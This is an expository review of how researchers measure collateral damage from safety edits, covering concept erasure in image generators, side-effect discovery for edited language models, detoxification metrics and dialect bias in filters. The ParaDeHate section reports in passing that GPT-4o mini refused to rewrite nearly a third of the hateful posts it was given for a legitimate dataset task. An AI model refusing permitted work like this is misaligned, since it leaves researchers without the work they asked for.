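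Erasing a concept did the most damage to closely related concepts. Erasing "cup" reduced accuracy for "wine glass" from about 91% to between 41% and 48%, depending on the method. In another example, every method that erased "blue couch" also left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

Damage to near neighbours can't explain the whole fall in preserve accuracy, though. The kitchen group contains only six objects besides the cup. If an edit reduced accuracy on all six to zero and left the other 72 untouched, overall accuracy would fall from 92% to about 85%. These methods averaged between 53% and 68%, so they also damaged many requests with no obvious connection to the target.

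The test of attribute leakage used prompts that pair the erased object with another one, such as a wooden bench and a bird. After the edit erased the bench, the generator sometimes drew a wooden bird. The researchers traced this to attention, the mechanism that links each word to parts of the picture. After the edit, the word "wooden" acted on the bird instead of mainly on the bench. The unedited model also put the attribute on the wrong object in about 35% of pictures, so only the increase over that rate counts as damage. The increase was 17 to 26 percentage points when measured with CLIP.

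Leakage was greatest for size, which may partly reflect framing. If a large couch vanishes from a picture of a couch and a donut, the donut may fill the frame, and a verifier could reasonably label it large. Framing does not explain a wooden bird, however. Preserve accuracy would miss this kind of damage if the verifier checked only whether the picture contained a bird.

### EraseBench and the choice of neighbours

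Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, chose neighbours by their relationship to the target. Their benchmark, EraseBench, appeared at ICCV, a computer vision conference, and covers more than 100 concepts. Some neighbours look like the target (cat and tiger), some are artists with similar styles (Degas and Cassatt), and some belong to the same broader category (goldfish and guppy). Others are things people mention together with the target (lock and key). A language model suggested many of the concepts, and people removed those that image generators could not draw reliably.

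Amara and colleagues tested five methods on Stable Diffusion, with at least ten prompts per concept and ten pictures per prompt. They used CLIP to check whether each picture showed the requested neighbour. The last column covers the group of visually similar objects and gives the share of pictures in which CLIP still detected the erased object.

| Method | Similar-looking objects kept | Similar artists kept | Paired objects kept | Erased object still recognised |
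|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% | 15.6% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% | 24.5% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% | 8.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% | 8.7% |

UCE preserved neighbours best but often failed to erase the target. For neighbours in the same broader category, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 66.9% with MACE, 60.1% with AdvUnlearn and 36.7% with Receler. The damage doesn't depend on appearance alone. Erasing "lock" with Receler reduced accuracy for its paired object, "key", from 98% to 30%, although the two look nothing alike.

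Averages hide large differences between individual neighbouring concepts. When Receler erased "cat", accuracy for "tiger" fell from 100% to 27%. AdvUnlearn left "tiger" at 99%, but it also left "kitten" at 87%, which should have fallen because kittens are cats. The evaluator needs to measure accuracy both for neighbours and for concepts that should be erased with the target, because a method can preserve the neighbours by erasing too narrowly.

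EraseBench and SEE give different results for distant concepts. In the tests of erasing "cat", "goat" and "seal", Amara and colleagues found that CLIP still recognised every house and hot-air balloon, whichever method they used. Yet SEE's averages imply widespread damage to unrelated objects. Both benchmarks tested UCE, MACE, ESD and AdvUnlearn on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the model and the methods don't explain the difference. The prompts might explain it. Most of SEE's prompts combine several attributes, as in "small red wooden fork", and an edited model may fail on such unusual combinations before it fails on a plain fork. Separate results for SEE's 79 prompts without attributes would help test this. It is well established that erasure damages near neighbours, but how much it damages everything else is uncertain.

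An edit can also reduce the quality of pictures of a neighbouring concept while leaving them recognisable. Amara and colleagues scored the pictures with a model trained on people's judgments of generated images, which gives higher scores to pictures with fewer visible distortions. Erasing "cat" lowered the score for related animals from 87.7 to between 72 and 75 with all three methods they tested this way. UCE scored 72.4, slightly below the other two, although it had been best at keeping neighbours recognisable. Common faults included misplaced limbs, cropped animals and blur.

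A model also answered questions about 6,246 pairs of prompts and pictures. The share of correct details for concepts the edits should have left intact fell from 77.6% to 74.3% with UCE, 68.6% with AdvUnlearn and 67.9% with MACE. These drops are smaller than one might expect from the CLIP results, partly because a picture that should show a tiger on a rocky outcrop still gets credit for the rocks if the tiger is missing.

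People's preferences agreed with these results. Eleven participants from the researchers' own institution each compared 50 pairs of pictures, one from the unedited model and one from UCE, without knowing which was which. They preferred the unedited model's pictures for overall quality and for having fewer distortions. Their answers were closer to neutral on whether the picture matched the label, which fits UCE's good recognition scores. Nine other participants reached similar conclusions about AdvUnlearn.

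EraseBench includes some concepts closer to real safety edits. It checks whether a model that no longer draws nudity can still draw the Venus de Milo, and whether one that no longer draws fights can still draw boxing. For these concepts, Amara and colleagues report only a score that combines successful erasure with preservation, so the results don't show how much harmless content each method lost.

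### Shared features as a cause of the damage

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, offer an explanation for the damage to neighbours. A diffusion model represents the visual content of each word in a prompt as a list of numbers, called a value vector. An earlier method, AdaVD, records the target's vector t and subtracts the matching component from the vector v of each word in a new prompt:

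new v = v − δ · [(t · v) / (t · t)] · t

The factor δ weakens the edit when v doesn't resemble t. But t also contains features of things the model should keep. For example, Snoopy's vector includes the features that make a picture look like a cartoon, and a celebrity's includes the features that all faces share.

In a simplified example, the three features are cartoon style, Snoopy's own appearance and Mickey Mouse's own appearance, so Snoopy is (1, 1, 0) and Mickey is (1, 0, 1). With the gate fully open, erasing Snoopy turns Mickey into (0.5, −0.5, 1), so Mickey loses half of his cartoon style.

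Upman and colleagues' correction, CARE, changes the direction that the edit removes. It takes the value vectors of a few concepts that should survive, called anchors, and computes

d = (C + γI)⁻¹ t

where C is a matrix that records how strongly the anchors use each feature, I is the identity matrix and γ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The method then subtracts the component along d instead of t. Features that the anchors use heavily count for less in d. In the example, suppose the anchors have only cartoon style, with a strength of 1, and γ is 0.2. The new direction is about (0.83, 5, 0), which is almost entirely Snoopy's own appearance. Mickey becomes (0.97, −0.16, 1) and keeps nearly all of his cartoon style. Snoopy becomes (0.81, −0.14, 0), still a cartoon but no longer Snoopy.

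To test CARE, Upman and colleagues computed FID separately for each kept concept. When they erased Snoopy, FID for Mickey was 5.72 with AdaVD and 4.43 with CARE (lower is better). When they erased Bruce Lee, FID for Tom Cruise was 13.11 with AdaVD and 5.89 with CARE. CARE also erased both targets more thoroughly, so a weaker edit can't explain the reduced damage. The CLIP score between the pictures and the target's name was 20.28 with AdaVD and 19.42 with CARE for Snoopy, and 20.67 and 18.42 for Bruce Lee. These results support the idea that shared features cause part of the damage.

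The correction is small next to the differences between erasure methods. With Snoopy erased, FID for Mickey was 118.01 with MACE and 33.06 with SPM, according to figures that Upman and colleagues took from AdaVD's evaluation, so AdaVD already had most of the improvement over those methods before the correction. Shared features also don't explain all of the damage, since legislators have little in common with Snoopy but their FID with AdaVD was 6.07, slightly worse than Mickey's. FID may not be comparable between subjects, because pictures of some subjects vary more than others, but the result is a reason to test distant concepts too.

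CARE also removes only part of the trade-off. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey together, scores for the kept concepts improved again, but Mickey's CLIP score rose from 19.93 with AdaVD to 22.55 with CARE, so CARE erased him less completely. When they erased Melania Trump, FID for Anne Hathaway worsened slightly, from 6.52 to 6.85.

A smaller γ protects the anchors more, and a large one turns CARE back into AdaVD. In a smaller test on Bruce Lee, the CLIP score fell abruptly from 30.01 at a γ of 0.10 to 17.19 at 0.20. The score at 0.10 was close to the unedited model's, so the edit had barely worked. A developer who tried only the lower values would measure excellent preservation, but the model would still draw Bruce Lee.

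The choice of anchors matters for the same reason. Anchors closely related to Bruce Lee weakened the erasure because CARE then also protected some of his features. Amara and colleagues saw a similar effect with other methods, which let developers list concepts to retain during the edit. Adding tigers and panthers to the list reduced the damage to those animals, but the more animals similar to cats they added, the more the erased cat reappeared. Listing unrelated things, such as houses and boats, did not prevent distortions in the similar animals.

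For a fair test, the evaluator's preserve set should include neighbouring concepts that the developer did not use as anchors or put on a retain list. Otherwise the result shows only that the method protected the concepts the developer chose to protect.

### Side effects that nobody listed in advance

A preserve set can reveal only the losses that its designer thought to check. This is a serious limitation for language models because their answers can change in subject, tone or honesty as well as in accuracy. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the answers and identifies what changed.

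The method first groups prompts by topic and gives them to both the original and the edited model. For each group, a strong language model reads 20 answers from each version and writes a short description of how they differ. This description is a hypothesis that may be wrong or apply only to those 40 answers.

A second language model then tests the hypothesis on prompts that were not given to the first. It receives the hypothesis and one answer at a time, without a label showing which version wrote the answer, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. If the hypothesis describes a real difference, the original model's answers should score higher.

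The AUC measures how well the scores separate the two versions. It is the probability that a random answer from the original model scores higher than a random answer from the edited one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two original answers score 80 and 60, and two edited answers score 70 and 30. The original answer scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

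Pope and colleagues use the Mann–Whitney test to calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a separation at least this good if the hypothesis were useless. Testing many hypotheses creates a further problem. With 135 useless hypotheses and the usual threshold of 0.05, about seven would pass by chance. They therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which

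p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / m) × 0.05

where m is the number of hypotheses. Every hypothesis up to that rank passes. With 135 hypotheses, the limit is about 0.0004 for the first and 0.0037 for the tenth. The procedure aims to keep the expected share of false findings among those that pass to 5% or less.

To check that the method could find a known change, the researchers secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the persona, even though the method used only prompts about other personas.

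They then tried it on real edits. The closest to a safety edit was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Prompts about personality and values produced 135 hypotheses, and none passed. Prompts that asked the model to complete sentences from Wikipedia produced 50, of which an average of ten passed. On these, the edited model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong, for example by assigning someone the wrong role. The effect was mild, with an average AUC of 0.59 among the hypotheses that passed.

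One edit changed ten facts in Llama 3, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards, the model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. Someone designing a preserve set might include questions about entertainers, but would be unlikely to check the answers for this error.

A standard test with fixed questions missed most of this. It measures how likely a model is to answer "yes" or "no" to statements about its personality, and editing changed those probabilities by only about 0.015 on average, and by 0.005 on statements about neuroticism. But when the two versions answered at length, the original wrote sympathetically about distress, while the edited one used diagnostic labels and named clinical scales. The second language model could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.73.

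The method doesn't need a fixed list of things to check, but it still depends on a fixed collection of prompts. If Pope and colleagues had used only the personality prompts, they would have found no side effects of forgetting Harry Potter. The method also examines typical answers, so it may miss rare failures. A hypothesis that passes may still be wrong in some details. It also describes a difference, which may be an improvement, so someone has to decide whether it counts as damage.

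The results also depend on which model does the scoring. Pope and colleagues repeated the scoring with other models and found reasonable agreement on the larger changes. But on the Wikipedia prompts for the Harry Potter edit, the correlation between two models' AUCs was only 0.24, so the details of that finding are less certain than they appear from the p-values.

The search costs about nine cents per hypothesis, so an evaluator can afford to run it before choosing a preserve set. Pope and colleagues suggest using the hypotheses that pass to choose targets for more specific tests. After the Albanian result, for example, a developer could add biographies of entertainers to the preserve set and check every later edit for the same fault.

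## Measuring meaning lost when text is rewritten

The words that make a sentence harmful often also carry part of its meaning. Suppose a tenant writes to a landlord, "The idiots you sent have not fixed the boiler, and this is the third time I've asked." A narrow rewrite changes only "idiots" to "workers." A broader one reads, "I would be grateful for an update on the boiler when you have a moment." Both remove the insult, but the broader one also omits the failed repair and the two earlier requests, so a landlord who received only that version wouldn't know that the tenant had a complaint.

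Researchers call this kind of rewriting detoxification. They usually score whether the harm is gone, whether the meaning is preserved, and whether the text reads naturally. Meaning matters most for collateral damage, and it is hard to score automatically.

### The usual scores

The standard measure of harm removed is

toxicity reduction = T(original) − T(rewrite)

where T is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how toxic a text is. Both of the tenant's rewrites would do well, so this score can't tell them apart.

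Counting the offensive words removed is simple, but it can give a different result from a toxicity classifier. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, collected 1,556 toxic Chinese texts, marked the toxic words, and had 17 language models rewrite the texts. Gemini-2.5-Pro removed 98.3% of the marked words, yet a classifier rated only 80.9% of its rewrites non-toxic. Some rewrites may have kept an attack in politer words. Wang and colleagues also think models that keep a strong emotional tone are more likely to fail this test, so the classifier may have mistaken anger for toxicity.

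The simplest score for meaning is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite. Other scores compare the rewrite with a reference, a safe version that a person wrote. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the word sequences that the rewrite shares with the reference, so it penalises a good paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference.

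BERTScore avoids this by comparing embeddings of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder takes the surrounding sentence into account, so the same word has different embeddings in different contexts. Each token in one text is matched with the most similar token in the other:

R = (1/|x|) Σ max cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) Σ max cos(yⱼ, xᵢ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here x is the reference, y is the rewrite, and |x| and |y| are their lengths in tokens. Recall, R, averages the best match for each token of the reference, so it falls when the rewrite leaves something out. Precision, P, does the same for the tokens of the rewrite, so it falls when the rewrite adds something. F1 combines the two. Many evaluators use the toxic original as x when they have no human-written reference.

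Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, because even unrelated sentences have fairly similar token embeddings. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. If b were 0.83, raw scores of 0.91 and 0.86 would become about 0.47 and 0.18. The order stays the same, but a gap that looked trivial now looks large.

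Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the outputs of 363 translation and captioning systems and found that it agreed with human judgments better than earlier scores did. But a translation is supposed to keep everything in its source, so this result doesn't show how well the score works when part of the source should be removed.

### What similarity to the original rewards

*LLM in the Loop*, which built the ParaDeHate dataset of rewritten hate speech, scores content by each rewrite's embedding similarity to the hateful original, and harm by the share of rewrites that a classifier labels non-toxic. One of its baselines leaves the text unchanged, so its output is perfectly similar to the original.

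| Method | Content score | Accepted as non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the original unchanged | 1.00 | 31% |
| Delete the toxic words | 0.96 | 65% |
| BART, a language model trained on the dataset | 0.78 | 95% |
| The dataset's own rewrites | 0.74 | 98% |

These methods rank in exactly the opposite order on the content score and the harm score. The dataset's own rewrites, which are the standard for the others, rank last on content.

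Real systems show a similar pattern. In Wang and colleagues' results, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen3-4B, GPT-o1 and QwQ-32B had the highest content scores. A second classifier, which sorted rewrites into toxic, neutral and polite, labelled 36% to 40% of each model's rewrites as toxic, and only one of the other 13 models had a share that high. GPT-4o had the lowest share of toxic rewrites (18%), but its content score was lower than those of all four models. An evaluator who looked only at content would have preferred the models that left the most harmful text in place.

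Similarity scores can also miss a complete reversal of meaning. Suppose a rewriter changes a tenant's message from "The people you sent have not fixed the boiler" to "The people you sent have fixed the boiler". Eight of the nine words survive. If each matches its counterpart at 0.97 and the best match for "not" is 0.60, recall is 0.93, precision is 0.97 and F1 is about 0.95. BERTScore has an option to give rare words more weight, but this would make the problem worse because "not" is a common word and would count for less.

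*Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) describes negation as one of the main weaknesses of embedding-based similarity. Scores based on shared words have the same weakness, since losing one word, such as "not", barely changes the overlap. Substituting a word can also reverse the meaning, as when Park's narrow rewrite called a dumb comment "thoughtful".

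These scores also detect changes in tone poorly. Wang and colleagues describe a customer's angry complaint about a slow delivery, which a rewriter makes so polite that the customer service agent misunderstands how dissatisfied the customer is. GPT-o1 and Qwen3-4B had almost the same content scores, 95.1 and 95.3 out of 100, but the classifier labelled 4.8% of GPT-o1's rewrites as polite and 11.2% of Qwen3-4B's. Across all 17 models, content scores ranged from 92.5 to 95.6, while the share of rewrites labelled polite ranged from 4.8% to 21.5%.

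Annotators compared 100 pairs of rewrites, each with one neutral and one overly polite version, and chose the version that better kept the speaker's intent while removing the toxicity. They chose the neutral version 79 times.

An evaluator can check for such losses with the same kind of questions that work for pictures. For the tenant's message, the evaluator might ask whether the boiler works, how many times the tenant has asked, and whether the tenant is satisfied. A reader couldn't answer the first two questions from the broader rewrite, and would get the first one wrong from the rewrite without "not".

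### Agreement with human ratings in nine languages

The largest comparison of these scores with human ratings is the nine-language benchmark by Protasov and colleagues. It uses the outputs of 20 detoxification systems on 100 toxic sentences in each language, about 16,600 pairs of texts. Native speakers judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning of the original, how fluent it was, and which of the two texts was more toxic. The researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each automatic score and these judgments.

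The combined content score uses both the toxic original and a human-written version, weighted 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. It was expected to do better than similarity to the original alone, but the simpler measure had the highest correlation in five of the nine languages: Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi.

Protasov and colleagues suggest that raters cared more about whether a rewrite kept the original meaning than whether it resembled the human version. The question probably contributed, because raters had to say whether the rewrite meant the same as the toxic original, and a rewrite that keeps the insult does. A high correlation with their answers therefore doesn't show that a score distinguishes a good edit from one that changed nothing.

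The older overall score was the product of the probability that the rewrite is non-toxic, its similarity to the original, and chrF, the character-overlap measure that measured fluency poorly. This score had the lowest correlation of the three overall scores in every language, and chrF is one likely reason.

The researchers' replacement score uses XCOMET-lite, a compressed version of a neural network for rating translations, instead of chrF. XCOMET-lite evaluates the original, the rewrite and the human version together. The new score is a product that also includes the combined content score and a toxicity score that uses both baselines. It had the highest correlation in Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi and Russian, while a simpler product without the combined content score did best in Chinese, English, Spanish and Ukrainian. The case for replacing the old score is strong, but the benchmark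 gives only mixed support for including the combined content score.

Protasov and colleagues also asked six language models to judge the same texts. In six languages, the combined score agreed with human judgments of content better than any of the models did. The models often did better on fluency, where Llama 3.3 70B led in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian. These models are now old, so a current one might do better on content too.

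### Park's comparison of narrow and broad rewriting

Park's study showed how people weigh lost meaning against remaining harm, which correlations can't do, by asking them which of two rewrites was more appropriate as a detoxified version. The study used 60 English inputs, half written or selected for the study and half from HateXplain, a collection of social media posts in which people had marked the harmful words. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote a localised and a whole-sentence version of each input.

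All 31 annotators compared all 60 pairs, giving 1,860 judgments, without knowing which method had produced which text. Park counted an input as a win for one method if more annotators chose it than chose the other method or "no clear difference". Park had also divided the inputs into a strong and a mild group.

| Group | Whole-sentence rewrite preferred | Localised rewrite preferred | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
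| Strong (30 inputs) | 13 | 14 | 3 |
| Mild (30 inputs) | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| All (60 inputs) | 39 | 15 | 6 |

The overall preference for whole-sentence rewriting comes almost entirely from the mild group. This is surprising, because a mild insult might seem to need only a small repair. Park calculated that a split this uneven would occur about once in 8,000 times if the groups did not differ, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

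Annotators also chose one main reason for each preference. When they preferred the localised version, 41.7% said that it avoided unnecessary changes and 26.8% that it better preserved the meaning. When they preferred the whole-sentence version, 36.0% said that the localised version left too much harm, 29.0% that the whole-sentence version removed toxicity more effectively, and only 8.6% that it preserved the meaning. The overall preference for the whole-sentence version is therefore mostly evidence that it removed more harm, and annotators may have accepted some lost meaning in return.

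The automatic scores show the same trade-off on the 30 inputs from HateXplain. The localised rewrites had a mean BERTScore of 0.911 against the original, compared with 0.862 for the whole-sentence rewrites, but they reduced toxicity less, by a mean of 0.424 compared with 0.527. Park repeated the measurement with five language models and 300 posts, and the localised version had the higher BERTScore with every model. A developer who chose by BERTScore alone would pick localised rewriting, although people preferred it for only a quarter of the 60 inputs. Combining BERTScore with toxicity reduction doesn't settle which method is better, because the ranking depends on how the two are weighted.

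Park then gave the same 60 pairs to two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each judged every pair in both orders, and Park recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order. The models chose the whole-sentence version for 42 and 46 inputs respectively, a stronger overall preference than people showed, but they did not reproduce the difference between the groups. Among inputs with a clear winner, the localised version won 48 percentage points more often in the strong group than in the mild one when people judged. The difference was 2 points for GPT-4o and −3 points for GPT-4o-mini.

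The models agreed with people on 67.4% and 68.9% of the inputs where both had a clear preference. A judge that always chose the whole-sentence version would have done slightly better, matching people on 39 of their 54 clear preferences, or 72%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.07 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for GPT-4o-mini, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator would have to check this on texts that people have also judged.

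Park cautions against generalizing too far from these results. Having 31 annotators makes the preference on each input fairly certain, but there are only 60 inputs, all in English and all rewritten by one model. A stronger model might not have replaced "dumb" with "thoughtful", an error in the mild group. The division into mild and strong groups is also rough. Park assigned posts that HateXplain labels as hate speech to the strong group and offensive posts to the mild one, sorted the other 30 inputs by judgment, and had no one check the labels. The results therefore don't justify a rule such as "rewrite mild insults broadly and severe ones narrowly".

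The localised prompt both identified the harmful words and restricted the changes, and either could have caused the difference in results between the two methods. People had supplied or marked the harmful words in advance, whereas a deployed system would have to find them and would sometimes fail. Annotators rated how well the meaning survived only for the version they preferred, so Park doesn't use those ratings to compare the methods. The study is good evidence that people object both to harm left behind and to needless change, but it doesn't measure how much meaning either method loses.

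### Fixed similarity cutoffs

*LLM in the Loop* used a similarity cutoff of 0.70, chosen after looking at a sample of texts, to check GPT-4o mini's judgments of whether each rewrite kept the original's meaning. Kappa between the labels from the cutoff and those from GPT-4o mini was 0.55, which is moderate agreement. Since neither set of labels came from people, the figure doesn't show which was right when they disagreed.

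The same cutoff caught none of the faulty rewrites in *AraDetox*, a dataset of 84,000 rewrites of 10,500 harmful Arabic posts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the rewrites in Modern Standard Arabic and three regional dialects. Every rewrite passed the 0.70 cutoff, and the lowest similarity was 0.7504. But when three native speakers rated the rewrites of 300 posts, they judged that only 86.3% to 92.6% kept the original meaning, depending on the model and the variety of Arabic. They also found new content in 12.4% to 24.8% of the rewrites.

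The two datasets use different encoders, which partly explains the result. A similarity of 0.70 may be fairly high with one encoder but lower than almost any real rewrite would score with another. Before choosing a cutoff, an evaluator should at least compute the similarity of randomly paired texts, as Zhang and colleagues did for BERTScore. Better still, the evaluator can have people rate a sample and count how many failures each possible cutoff would let through.

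A similarity cutoff won't reliably separate good rewrites from bad ones if both get similar scores, which may be the case for AraDetox. Average similarity was about 0.92 to 0.93 for both models and every dialect, yet human ratings differed across these groups. The amount of rewriting was no better a guide. GPT-5's rewrites in Modern Standard Arabic changed the fewest characters of any group but preserved meaning least often. The dataset's creator acknowledges that high similarity doesn't guarantee that sarcasm, humour or a subtle stance has survived.

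The human ratings in AraDetox probably understate the damage that an unsupervised system would cause. Before the rating began, AraDetox regenerated any output that was a refusal, a summary or a rewrite that substantially changed the meaning, and a native speaker checked the new versions. ParaDeHate also leaves out difficult cases. GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite 3,629 of the 11,905 hateful posts even after a second attempt, so nearly a third never entered the dataset. A developer whose system has to handle every message would need to count refusals as well as bad rewrites.

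### Unequal damage across dialects

An average can also hide damage that falls mainly on one group of speakers. Early evidence came from edits to language models rather than to finished texts. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied several methods to GPT-2 that make a model produce less toxic text. They measured the damage with perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict:

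perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ))

where N is the number of tokens and p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it generates text. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in English typical of white Americans, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that used words for minority groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Another method, GeDi, adjusts the model's probabilities using a second, smaller model. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in English typical of white Americans. At GeDi's strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

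Xu and colleagues also had GPT-2 and the edited models continue the first halves of 100 tweets, and three human raters compared each pair of continuations. The edited models did worse on African American English in fluency, style and especially staying on topic. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, and many abusive comments mention minorities, so a classifier learns to treat both the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of toxicity.

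*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also found that detoxification did more damage to African American English. It notes that the dialect made up only 0.07% of the documents in a common training collection, so models handled it worse even before the edit.

These models are outdated, but recent studies suggest that unequal treatment continues. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that check prompts for image generators. They had a language model translate 2,400 harmless prompts and 2,216 harmful ones into five dialects of English. A filter called NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. With this filter, a user who writes in either of the last two dialects is more than twice as likely to have a harmless request blocked or rewritten.

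The bias differs from filter to filter. NSFW-T flagged Indian English about as often as standard English, and Jamaican English about half as often. OpenAI's moderation service rarely flagged harmless prompts in standard English. It caught 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English, but about 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Speakers of a dialect can therefore face more collateral damage with one filter and more residual harm with another.

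Kim and colleagues also added random typos to standard English prompts until their embeddings had changed as much as those of the dialect versions. The typos did not have the same effect, so the filters were reacting to the dialect, not just to unusual spelling. Retraining NSFW-T on equal amounts of each dialect reduced the bias. The dialect prompts were machine translations, so the rates for text by real speakers may differ.

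Rewriting a text may erase its dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models on real tweets and found that all six tended to prefer continuations in standard English, even when the preceding text was in African American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The study did not measure safety edits, since the models weren't removing anything harmful, but a detoxification system built on such a model would probably standardise the dialect while removing an insult.

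*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which models converted text to and from African American English and routinely lost the meaning and tone of the African American English. Telling a model to keep the speaker's voice may not prevent this. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of how language models rewrite personal stories, found that such instructions made the changes smaller but mostly left their direction the same.

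The usual scores may even improve when this loss occurs. If a classifier rates African American English as more toxic than standard English, a rewrite that only changes the dialect will be scored as less toxic. Similarity scores may also stay high, because the topic and most of the content are unchanged.

The language variety used in the rewrite can also affect tone. Classifiers labelled 72–75% of the original posts in AraDetox as negative. That share fell to 49–60% for rewrites in Modern Standard Arabic, but only to 65–74% for rewrites in regional dialects. A system that rewrites everything in the standard language may therefore make angry speakers sound calmer than they are.

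None of these studies directly measures how much more meaning a detoxifying rewrite loses in one dialect than in another. An evaluator could give the same rewriter one complaint written in two dialects and compare how much meaning each version loses. The corpus from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* would be a good starting point, since it pairs 17,479 real tweets with machine translations into standard English. The evaluator should also include harmless texts, because any change of dialect in them is damage.

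The raters should be native speakers of each dialect. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of Tatar, notes that even people can fail to recognise toxic content if they don't know a community's norms. Raters without that knowledge could mistake ordinary dialect for an insult and count its removal as an improvement.

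## How well image scores agree with human judgment

Image scores need to be checked against human judgment, as Protasov and colleagues did with scores for rewritten text. How well the scores agree with people depends on the question people are asked. DreamSim agreed closely with people about which of two edits had changed a picture more, but similarity scores agree poorly with people about which edit is better.

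### How researchers test agreement

People find it hard to rate the similarity of two pictures consistently on a scale, so researchers usually ask for comparisons. In a forced choice, a rater sees a reference picture and two candidates, and picks the candidate closer to the reference. In an odd-one-out test, the rater sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the other two.

The evaluator then counts how often the top-scoring picture matches the choice of a rater picked at random. Suppose five raters choose among three pictures and their votes split 3, 1 and 1. If the most popular picture scores highest, the score agrees with a random rater 60% of the time. Two choices drawn at random in those proportions agree only 44% of the time, because 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. The second figure measures how often people agree with each other, and a good score can exceed it.

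For longer lists of pictures, researchers use rank correlation, which looks only at order. To test whether the size of the score means anything, they need linear correlation, usually Pearson's coefficient:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is the score for each picture, y is the size of the change that people perceive, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The coefficient r is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. Suppose four edits have perceived sizes of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the score gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The score ranks the edits correctly, so the rank correlation is 1. The linear correlation is 0.90, even though the last step in the score is six times as large as each of the others. So r can be high even when equal perceived changes produce very unequal changes in the score.

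A score can match people's forced choices without correctly measuring how large a difference they see. If a score always picks the picture that people consider closer to the original, so does its square. An edit that scores 0.4 is twice as far from the original as one that scores 0.2, but four times as far after squaring. Both versions fit people's choices equally well, so those choices can't show which ratio is right. A developer who reduces LPIPS from 0.10 to 0.05 has not necessarily halved the damage that people see.

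### The comparisons behind LPIPS and DreamSim

LPIPS and DreamSim were both trained on raters' forced choices between images. According to *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025), the LPIPS raters saw patches with low-level distortions, such as blur and noise, while the DreamSim raters saw generated images that varied in several ways. Neither group looked at edited pictures and identified what the edit had damaged.

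Both scores also give a single number for overall similarity, but an evaluator often cares about one thing, such as a bystander's face. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, measured how much this matters. They generated about 24,000 sets of three images and asked people to pick the odd one out in a named aspect, such as colour, lighting or pose. Five people judged each combination of images and aspect, and the researchers dropped an aspect if three or more of the five couldn't tell. This left more than a million votes.

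On the test images, two randomly chosen human answers to the same question matched 67.5% of the time, and guessing would have matched a human answer 33.3% of the time. LPIPS matched human answers 46.2% of the time and DreamSim 50.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models, reached 58.4%. Wang and colleagues then trained a vision-language model on their data to produce TPIPS, a similarity score that takes a written description of the aspect to compare. TPIPS came within 2.8 points of the human agreement rate.

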